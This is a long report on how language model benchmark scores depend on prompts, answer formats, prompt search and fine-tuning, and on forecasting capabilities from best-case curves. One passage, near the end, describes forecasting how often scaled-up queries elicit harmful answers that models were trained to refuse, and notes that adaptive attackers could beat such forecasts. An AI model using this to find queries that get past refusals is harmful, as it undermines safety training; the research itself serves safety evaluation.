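With the weak prompt, the score falls from 0.46 to 0.29 over the first three model sizes, even though both skills improve. A forecaster who had only those results would probably predict a further fall, but the fourth model scores 0.59. With the strong prompt, the score rises throughout.

The formula also implies that a score far below chance is a sign of knowledge. For a model that does better than chance on plain questions, A can't be lower than 1 − q, so a score of 0.29 means q is at least 0.71. A score of 0.50 is much less informative, because the model may know nothing or may know all the answers and miss half the negations.

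### How well the formula fits

Zhang and colleagues used essentially this formula in a simulation. They let knowledge rise in a straight line and understanding of negation rise along an S-shaped curve, and the combined score was U-shaped. They meant the formula to explain the shapes of curves rather than to predict scores, and their measurements suggest it would predict scores badly. The second version of the largest further-trained model got 94% of the plain questions right and 95% of the same-or-different questions. Guessing would get half of the latter right, so they convert 95% into a u of 0.90. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85% on negated questions, but the model scored 56% with the plain prompt. Evidently, a model can recognize that two sentences differ and still not use the negation when it answers.

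The scores can also be used to estimate u. The largest GPT-3 model had a q of 0.76, so its scores imply a u of about 0.17 with the plain prompt, 0.52 with the hint and 0.79 with chain-of-thought. These values are in the expected order, but they can't confirm the formula because they come from the scores it is supposed to explain.

More surprisingly, solved examples without reasoning lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33% to 22%, and the largest Cohere model's from 38% to 8%. McKenzie and colleagues also found that examples hurt Anthropic's larger models on this task, although a single example had helped PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format of the answers from such examples, but not how the answers relate to the questions. In terms of the formula, the examples would raise q and leave u near zero, which lowers the score. If so, adding information to a prompt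 makes it stronger only if the information helps with the missing skill, and there is no obvious way to know that before running the test.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment changed the training data instead of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues took sentences labelled as positive or negative and added a remark to each, such as "This does suggest it is good." A small share of the remarks contained a negation ("This does not suggest it is good"). They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on this text and had them complete both kinds of remark.

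Accuracy on the plain remarks always rose with model size. On the negated ones, accuracy fell with size when 0.01% of the training remarks had a negation, fell and then rose at 0.1%, and rose at 1%. Training on the data three times instead of once turned the falling curve into a U-shaped one and the U-shaped curve into a rising one. This is good evidence that training on negation can determine the direction of the curve, at least in small models on an artificial task, but it does not show that a prompt works the same way as extra training.

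The experiment may also explain why models learn to understand negation late. Training reduces the average error, and negated sentences are a small part of most text, so a model at first reduces its error more by learning other things. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous test to others.

### Choosing a letter or scoring the answer's text

The answer format can also keep a model's score from reflecting what it knows. OLMES compares picking a letter from a list with scoring each answer's text without a list, and these two formats require different skills.

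The lettered format requires the model to connect each letter with the option beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call this symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. In one of their examples, the options are pizza, a lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and still chose A after they reordered the list so that A was French beans.

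To measure the skill, researchers put the four options of 100 science questions in every possible order and counted how often a model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always says A gets 25% on this measure. GPT-2 and a small instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored close to that. Codex and Instruct Davinci, two large models that OpenAI had developed from GPT-3, scored far above it. GPT-3 itself scored about half as high as those two.

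This matched their results on the full set of 500 questions. GPT-3 scored 57.4% with answer text and 41.4% with letters, but Codex scored 65.6% with answer text and 83.0% with letters. Codex is GPT-3 with further training on code, so the better format changed without any increase in model size. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on code teaches symbol binding because programs often use labels to refer to things. They did not test this, and a small model trained on code did no better than GPT-2.

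A lettered answer format tends to keep the curve flat, while a missed negation can make it fall. Suppose a model can use the letters with probability s, knows the answer with probability k, and guesses among four options when it can't use the letters. Its score is sk + (1 − s)/4, which stays near 25% while s is close to zero, however much the model knows. A knowledgeable model that misses a negation picks the wrong answer instead of guessing.

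The table gives scores in both formats for six of the models that Gu and colleagues tested, in order of average performance. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, text | HellaSwag, letter | HellaSwag, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
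| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, scores rise much more steeply when models answer with letters than when they answer with the answer text. Size is only part of the reason. Of two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters each, the newer scored 66.9% with letters and the older 27.2%, but they were only five points apart with answer text. Gu and colleagues also tested the newer model during training on a broad set of school and professional subjects. Its score with letters stayed at chance until it had read about 400 billion tokens, although its score with answer text already showed that it was learning the subjects.

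Keeping the better of the two scores, as OLMES does, avoids the flat stretch at the bottom, and the gap between formats is usually too large to be chance. On three of the benchmarks, Gu and colleagues tried small changes to the wording and the solved examples. Averaging over these variants moved no score by more than 1.4 points, while the formats differed by 20 points or more. But with answer text, the tester has to correct for length because long answers are less probable than short ones, and the format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". The combined curve may also bend where the better format changes, so extending it from the weak models alone would miss the steeper rise that begins once models can use the letters.

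### Formats that models prefer

The better format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 fairly recent models without solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with answer text. On HellaSwag, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with answer text. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed these gaps but often did not close them.

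Lee and colleagues think that answer text suits HellaSwag because models learn by continuing text, which is what the task asks for. This is plausible but untested, and answer text does not always score higher. With five solved examples, Llama 3 70B did about equally well on HellaSwag in both formats. In Gu and colleagues' tests on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the 22 models averaged 17.8 points higher with answer text, but Llama 3 70B scored 91.6% with letters and 83.1% with answer text.

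Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier, a small program, to choose the best format for each question, and compared its scores with those from using the better single format for the whole benchmark. When the classifier learned from human-written rules about the questions' grammar, scores mostly fell, by an average of 17 points on one set of science questions. When it learned from which format had worked for the model, scores rose by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, but fell by 1.2 on MMLU, the broad test of school and professional subjects. They conclude that testing with a single fixed format may underestimate what models can do.

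The gains may come from the classifier seeing the correct answer. Lee and colleagues list the index of the answer among its inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could exploit a model that always picks A in the lettered format by choosing that format whenever A was correct and answer text the rest of the time. Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.7% on PIQA with answer text. Choosing formats this way would raise that to about 88%, because A should be correct for half of the two-option questions, and the reported score is 88.4%. On HellaSwag, which has four options, the same calculation gives 72%, and the reported score is 71.8%. The match could be a coincidence, but until someone repeats the experiment without the answer index, the gains are weak evidence that choosing a format for each question reveals hidden ability.

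## How can the best achievable performance of a model be measured?

Testers measure a model's best achievable performance by trying different methods and keeping the highest score, which is only a lower bound. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems with one prompt, it might solve more with a prompt nobody has tried. Testers can measure the best achievable performance completely only when there are few enough methods to try them all, as with the two answer formats in OLMES. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so most searches end when the budget runs out.

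The best observed score may also overstate how well the winning method would do on new questions, because test scores depend partly on luck and the highest-scoring method has usually benefited from more of it than the others. The same score may still underestimate the best performance the model can achieve.

A best score means little unless the tester also reports the set of methods tried, the budget and the rule for choosing the best one. For example, others can repeat a team's procedure on next year's model if the team reports 62% as the best of 16 sets of examples, chosen on 100 separate questions, but not if it reports only "62% with our best prompt". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests.

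### Automatic prompt optimisation

In prompt optimisation, a program proposes prompts, scores them on questions with known answers and returns the best one. The tester then runs that prompt on test questions that the program did not use.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tried this on seven benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing framework that normally gives every model the same prompt. They compared five methods. The baseline was HELM's usual instruction with no solved examples and no request for reasoning. The second method put that instruction into the template of DSPy, a tool for building prompts, and the third also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two methods searched for a better prompt:

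- BFRS has the model answer training questions and keeps its good answers as possible examples. It then tries 16 random sets of up to three examples on validation questions and returns the set with the highest score.
- MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions. It tries 13 combinations of instruction and examples, and uses the scores so far to decide what to try next.

The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

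| Model | Baseline, % correct | Reasoning requested | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The best method added about 6 points on average, and nearly all of that came from asking for reasoning. The two searches added only 0.1 points more, although their prompts were about 1,600 tokens longer. The searches were very small, with even the most expensive costing less than $10, so this doesn't show that searching is useless.

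A prompt search can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the baseline prompt and 56.5% with the prompt that MIPROv2 chose. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, which is too noisy to separate good prompts from bad ones reliably. Keeping the baseline prompt in the set of methods guards against this.

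Scoring each model with its best method changed the ranking of the models on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 points behind, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The change on medical calculations is more convincing, because o3-mini led 34.0% to 21.0% with the baseline prompt and lost that lead when both models had to write out their reasoning.

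Although the search programs never saw the test questions, Aali and colleagues picked the best of the five methods by its test score. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest score would add about 1.5 points to the result on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal ones from the software company SAP. In their main procedure, GPT-4o gives feedback on a model's answers to a few training questions and proposes a new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it scores higher on up to 100 validation questions. This process repeats for 24 steps.

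Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimisation averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 means they are unrelated. However, some of the models were so close together that their order was mostly chance. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% after optimisation, and four of them had scored in much the same range before. Other problems are that each optimisation ran only once, one dataset's test questions included its training questions, and the detailed results for MMLU mostly repeat the figures for GSM8K.

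Some individual gains are too large to be chance. One model went from 24.6% to 73.1% at extracting data from delivery notes. Another went from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, but at least part of that gain came from avoiding scoring errors. Like Khan's original rule, the scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it misread some correct replies. The optimised prompt instructed the model to put its final answer at the end, which prevented these errors without improving its arithmetic.

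### Fine-tuning every model before the test

A tester who can change a model's parameters can also fine-tune it on the task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* because some developers include exam-style questions in the main training run and others don't, which leaves models unequally prepared for the test.

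Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

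As a check, the researchers gave some of the older models extra practice. These models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the unpractised versions, but the difference disappeared when both groups got the full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also changed the shape of the scaling curves. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points, so the curve started to rise at a smaller scale and became closer to linear in the logarithm of compute. A forecaster with only small models might see a flat curve without fine-tuning and a rising one with it.

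In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, with five passes through the training data at each of three learning rates (how much the parameters change at each step). They then tested the version that scored best on validation questions.

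After fine-tuning, different benchmarks ranked the models much more similarly. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it increased for 274 of the 276 pairs. A single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 70% before, and models trained with more compute scored higher on this factor. This suggests that scores after fine-tuning may be easier to extrapolate, though the study did not test any forecasts. The researchers left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve, so the method probably looks more reliable than it is.

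Many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of data matters. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different reasoning datasets, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

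1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each benchmark question several times, and gets a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. This stage uses the test questions but not the correct answers.

Changing the problem in the first stage moved the score by less than one point. Training on the test questions could make the scores misleadingly high, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

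They then compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other groups had trained further to reason. In published scores, these versions led by 27 points on average. After the two-stage training, almost none of that lead remained, although versions that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some advantage. The published scores come from several papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the original gap.

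Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because giving the original model similar training may have taught it what the other versions had already learned. It is hard to tell whether training reveals an ability or teaches it, particularly with 600,000 practice problems. A forecaster may only need to ask who could do the same training. Fine-tuning belongs in the set of methods for a model with downloadable parameters, since anyone can fine-tune it, but not for a model that users can only reach through a website that offers no fine-tuning.

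### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose that a tester tries 20 answer formats on 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every format. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The best format will therefore score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59%, even though it is no better than the others. With 1,000 questions the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and the best score averages about 53%. In general, the bias is about

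κ × √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the true accuracy, N is the number of questions, and κ depends on the number of formats. κ is 1.16 for 5 formats, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so it grows slowly.

Testers usually try every format on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. Easy questions raise all the scores together, so they give no format an advantage. When the errors of any two formats have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the example with 100 questions, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the average best score from 59% to 57%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 54%.

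Formats usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that is luck:

(1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between formats. If the true accuracies of the 20 formats have a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck adds independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, then s is about 7.1 and h² is one half. The format with the highest measured score will be about 13 points above the average, and half of that lead will carry over to new questions.

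This bias matters for forecasts because people tend to try more methods on newer models. In the next table, four successive models all have a true accuracy of 50% with every format, and only the number of formats tried changes. The errors are independent.

| Model | Formats tried | Average best score, 100 questions | Average best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
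| Second | 5 | 55.8 | 51.8 |
| Third | 20 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Fourth | 100 | 62.5 | 54.0 |

With 100 questions, the scores rise by 12.5 points although the models have not improved. A forecaster who extended this curve would predict further progress.

The tester can remove the effect of luck by picking the best format on one set of questions and reporting its score on a separate, held-out set. All four models in the table would then average 50%, however many formats the tester had tried. This works only if the tester doesn't search again after seeing the held-out score. Splitting the questions also makes both the choice of format and the final score less precise.

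Models need equal search budgets even when they are scored on held-out questions. When some formats really are better, a longer search will find better ones, and that gain carries over to new questions. If newer models get longer searches, the curve mixes better models with more search effort, and held-out questions can't separate the two. Held-out questions are still needed when budgets are equal, because the bias from choosing and scoring a format on the same questions depends on the model's true accuracy. With 20 formats and 100 questions, the bias is about 9 points at a true accuracy of 50% but less than 6 at 90%, so a real rise from 50% to 90% would look like 36 points instead of 40.

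In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose measuring, for each search budget, the average score on new questions of whatever prompt the search returns. This evaluates the search procedure rather than a single prompt that may have scored well by chance, and plotting it against the budget shows whether performance keeps rising or levels off. In tests with 11 models on MMLU-Pro, they found that reporting the winning prompt's score from the search itself could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

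Their own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions into two parts, weights the candidate prompts by their scores on one part, and evaluates them on the other. But in the main experiments, a prompt that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 11% more weight. The result is close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, so it would underestimate the best achievable performance. Measuring that would require a rule that puts most of the weight on the best prompt.

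In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how large the bias is on real leaderboards, where people select the best of many models rather than the best of many prompts. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

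A bias of about one point matters for deciding who holds the record, but much less for a long-range forecast. For example, Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points. However, Xu and colleagues treat each entry as fixed, so their estimate of the bias excludes any lucky gains from developers tuning an entry on the same public tasks.

### How the best score grows with effort

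A single best score doesn't show how many trials it took to get. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the average best score against the number of trials. The paper proposed this for settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate, but the calculation also works for prompts.

The best of n random trials is at most v only if all n trials are at most v. If one trial has probability P(V ≤ v) of this, then n trials have probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The average best score is therefore

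Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the observed scores v. A researcher can estimate these probabilities from trials that have already finished, so the curve needs no extra experiments.

For example, Kojima and colleagues' four prompts scored 17.7%, 33.8%, 78.7% and 93.0% on MultiArith. If a tester picks among them at random, the formula gives an average best score of 55.8% after one try, 72.7% after two and 85.6% after four.

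Which of two methods performs better can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network on rating the sentiment of sentences. The simple classifier did better on average with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. Reporting only the best result after 50 trials would have hidden this.

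*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula tends to give values that are too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The values are too low because the formula allows the tester to draw the same prompt twice, which wastes a try. In the MultiArith example, averaging over all pairs of different prompts gives 78.4% after two tries instead of 72.7%. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one about which model was better.

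The curve can't exceed the best score in the data, so it always levels off as n grows. A flat end is therefore not evidence that more effort would be useless. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about results beyond the trials they ran.

### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

Extending the curve further requires an assumption about the rare, very successful attempts that a small test is likely to miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models give harmful answers they were trained to refuse. The paper defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. This measure is more informative than a count of successes, because a query that fails on the first try may still have a small chance of succeeding.

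Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the behavior being tested) that only one query in n reaches. Researchers found that −log Q(n) follows a power law, which means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the best query in 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the best in 100 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving, the best query in 1,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the best in 10,000 will have 10⁻¹. A tester who tried 100 queries would probably see no successes, but under the power law, someone who tried 10,000 would be expected to find one that works about a tenth of the time.

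Jones and colleagues forecast by fitting the law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extending it. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast for harmful answers was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety because underestimates make a model look less risky than it is.

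They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing the queries, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that wrote fewer but better queries. The forecasts picked the better model for a given budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100.

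These forecasts are sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten values. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful reply instead of the probability of any useful reply. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, many but not all of the curves followed the law.

The law also assumes that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones. It can predict the result of making a hundred times as many attempts of the same kind, but an attacker who learns from each failure or finds a new kind of method could do better than the forecast.

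## Do best-case curves predict later models better than fixed-prompt curves?

Best-case curves may predict later models better, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have fitted curves to the best models at each level of compute, made forecasts for two levels of elicitation, and used fine-tuning to predict abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't yet show. None of the studies below tested, on one set of models, whether the best score from several prompts predicts later scores more accurately than the score from a single prompt.

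On Redefine Math, the forecast from the original prompt roughly matched the later score with that prompt, but was far too low for what the model could do. The fairest test is therefore to check each forecast against its own target first, then see which came closer to the best later score.

### How often fixed-prompt curves are regular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tested its models with few-shot prompts. They plotted the scores against validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen and falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

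Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, jumped along an S-shaped curve, or fell as models improved.

Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by checking how well a line fitted all the models, not by predicting held-out ones, so it isn't a success rate for forecasts. A forecaster who expected an S-shaped curve might also do well on some of the tasks they classed as irregular. The figure is still a useful baseline. Someone who picks a familiar benchmark, keeps the prompt fixed and expects a simple trend will often not find one.

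The trend also depends on details of the test. A second study tested different models on ten of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but rose steadily in the second. On BoolQ, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The two studies differed in their prompts, number of solved examples, answer formats and model designs, and for CommonsenseQA in the number of answer options, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the prompt.

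### A curve through the best models at each budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute and the post-training methods available at the time. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that scored models with downloadable parameters, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Many of these models are versions of the same few dozen base models, further trained by different people in different ways. They assigned each model the training compute of its base model, so a single level of compute can have dozens of scores. The upper edge of those scores shows what the best post-training achieved.

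They estimated this edge for six benchmarks. The table gives the results for 10^24 operations, about three times the compute of GPT-3.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score, % |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 |
| BBH | A mixed set of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | School and professional subjects | 56.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9 |
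| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 53.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 |

These are not the highest recorded scores. The highest of many scores tends to rise with the number of models, the same selection bias that affects prompt searches, and a single odd model can set it. Of the models built on Llama 3.2 1B, one scored 83% on BBH and the next best scored 36%. The top model's name includes "Benchmaxx", so its maker may have trained it for the benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate.

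They estimated the 98th percentile instead, the level that only 2% of models exceed. To find it, they fitted a curve that minimises the *pinball loss*. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the loss is

0.98 × r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below.

A model 10 points above the curve therefore adds 9.8 to the total, and a model 10 points below adds 0.2. Raising the curve reduces the loss until there are about 49 models below it for each one above, which puts 2% of them above. (In practice, they used a slightly smoothed version of this formula.)

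The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts at a floor and levels off at a ceiling:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Zhang and colleagues required b to be zero or more, so the fitted curve can be flat but cannot fall.

### Testing the curve on newer models

The researchers split the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, and then three quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it on the next. They also tried three alternatives: a single level for all models regardless of compute, a separate level for each band of compute, and a more flexible rising curve. Calibration error is the gap between the share of newer models that fall under the curve and the intended 98%.

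| Curve | Calibration error, points | Pinball loss (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One level for all models | 3.60 | 6.23 |
| One level for each band of compute | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 2.21 | 4.93 |

The sigmoid's calibration error is weak evidence that it predicts well. A line at a score of 100% would predict nothing, yet its calibration error would be lower, at exactly 2.0 points, because every model would be at or under it. The pinball loss is more informative because it also penalises a curve for being far above the models. On that measure, the sigmoid beat the single level by 21% but was barely better than separate levels for each band, so most of the gain evidently comes from knowing a model's compute and little from the shape of the curve.

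The separate levels for each band could fall from one band to the next, but they predicted slightly worse than the curves that had to rise. This is weak evidence that the upper edge does rise. The sigmoid's shape can't show this because a rise is built into it.

The best-case curve was stable on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. It was meant to sit above 98% of models, and the share of newer models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of that target, so at most about 4% beat it. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, newer models beat the curve too often, mainly in the earliest comparison.

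A check over a longer period gave similar results. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves date from April 2024 to March 2026, so some came out a year after the leaderboard closed. The leaderboard curves still lay above the best scores of these models on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

The mathematics curve shifted substantially. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases comes from extra compute, because developers trained later models of the same size on more text. But a 13B model reaches 10^24 operations after about 13 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model. The mathematics estimate of 53.9% for that budget was therefore probably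 out of date within about a year.

### What these tests leave open

Every model on the leaderboard got the same prompts and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for the models they added. The best case in this study is therefore over post-training recipes, so the methods e in A(C, e) differ in their further training while the prompt stays fixed. The results show that an upper edge of this kind can hold steady for months on some tasks. An upper edge taken over prompts might behave differently, since a new prompt takes almost no effort to write and works on old models as well as new ones.

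Zhang and colleagues also checked each curve only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, to avoid extrapolating. But forecasters usually want predictions for models larger than any in the data. The paper's results for leading commercial models suggest that such extrapolation would work on some tasks and fail on others. GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on two sets of mathematics problems did not.

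Raw models' scores often fell as compute increased, while the upper edge seldom did, which seems to favour best-case curves more directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts raw accuracy. However, they compared individual raw models with the top of a large group, and a percentile of many scores is smoother than single scores even when the underlying trends are equally regular. A fairer comparison would give every raw model the same post-training and measure how often those scores fell. The gap between raw models and the upper edge also varied by task. It was small on MMLU-Pro but large on mathematics and instruction-following.

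Choosing which models to test should make best-case curves cheaper to measure. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves this way with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with only 5% on GPQA and MUSR. A study that tried many prompts on each model could save money in the same way.

### Two forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did extrapolate beyond their data, and at two levels of elicitation. Their forecasts have two steps:

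1. A straight line predicts a model's rating from its release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. This step uses only models that set a new record when they came out.
2. A sigmoid predicts the benchmark score from the rating. This step uses all the models.

The ratings are useful because they exist for nearly every leading model.

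Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after testing six on 38 leaderboard models, fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 points with the ratings as an intermediate step and 12.5 points when predicting scores directly from the release date. A factor calculated from other benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but it needs scores on all those benchmarks. The leaderboard gives every model the same prompts, and some of the tests covered only the next two months, so this check supports the method for fixed-prompt scores over short periods. Pimpale and colleagues did not run a similar check on the best published scores.

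The low-elicitation forecast extrapolates from the scores of 17 models in a simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast adds the best public results. With low elicitation, the forecast score on SWE-bench Verified is 54% in January 2026 and reaches 90% in January 2028. With high elicitation, it is 87% in January 2026 and reaches 90% around March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027).

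Claude Opus 4.5 had the best published score on SWE-bench Verified at the time, which Anthropic put at 80.9% (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). That was still the record in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The nearest equivalent to the simple scaffold is mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench project uses it to compare language models directly, with only a command line and a basic loop. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers 88 combinations of model and scaffold. In its results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, each scored 76.4% with mini-SWE-agent.

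| | Simple scaffold | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Best score by a model released by then | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Error | 22.4 points too low | 6.1 points too high |
| Forecast date for 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Score above 90% | July 2026 or earlier | April 2026 |

The high-elicitation forecast did much better, and its predicted date for reaching 90% was about right. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, although Anthropic had not yet made that model generally available. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% that month, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

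The low-elicitation forecast was wrong even about low-elicitation scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in the minimal scaffold, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 24 July 2026, so scores passed 90% at least a year and a half earlier than predicted.

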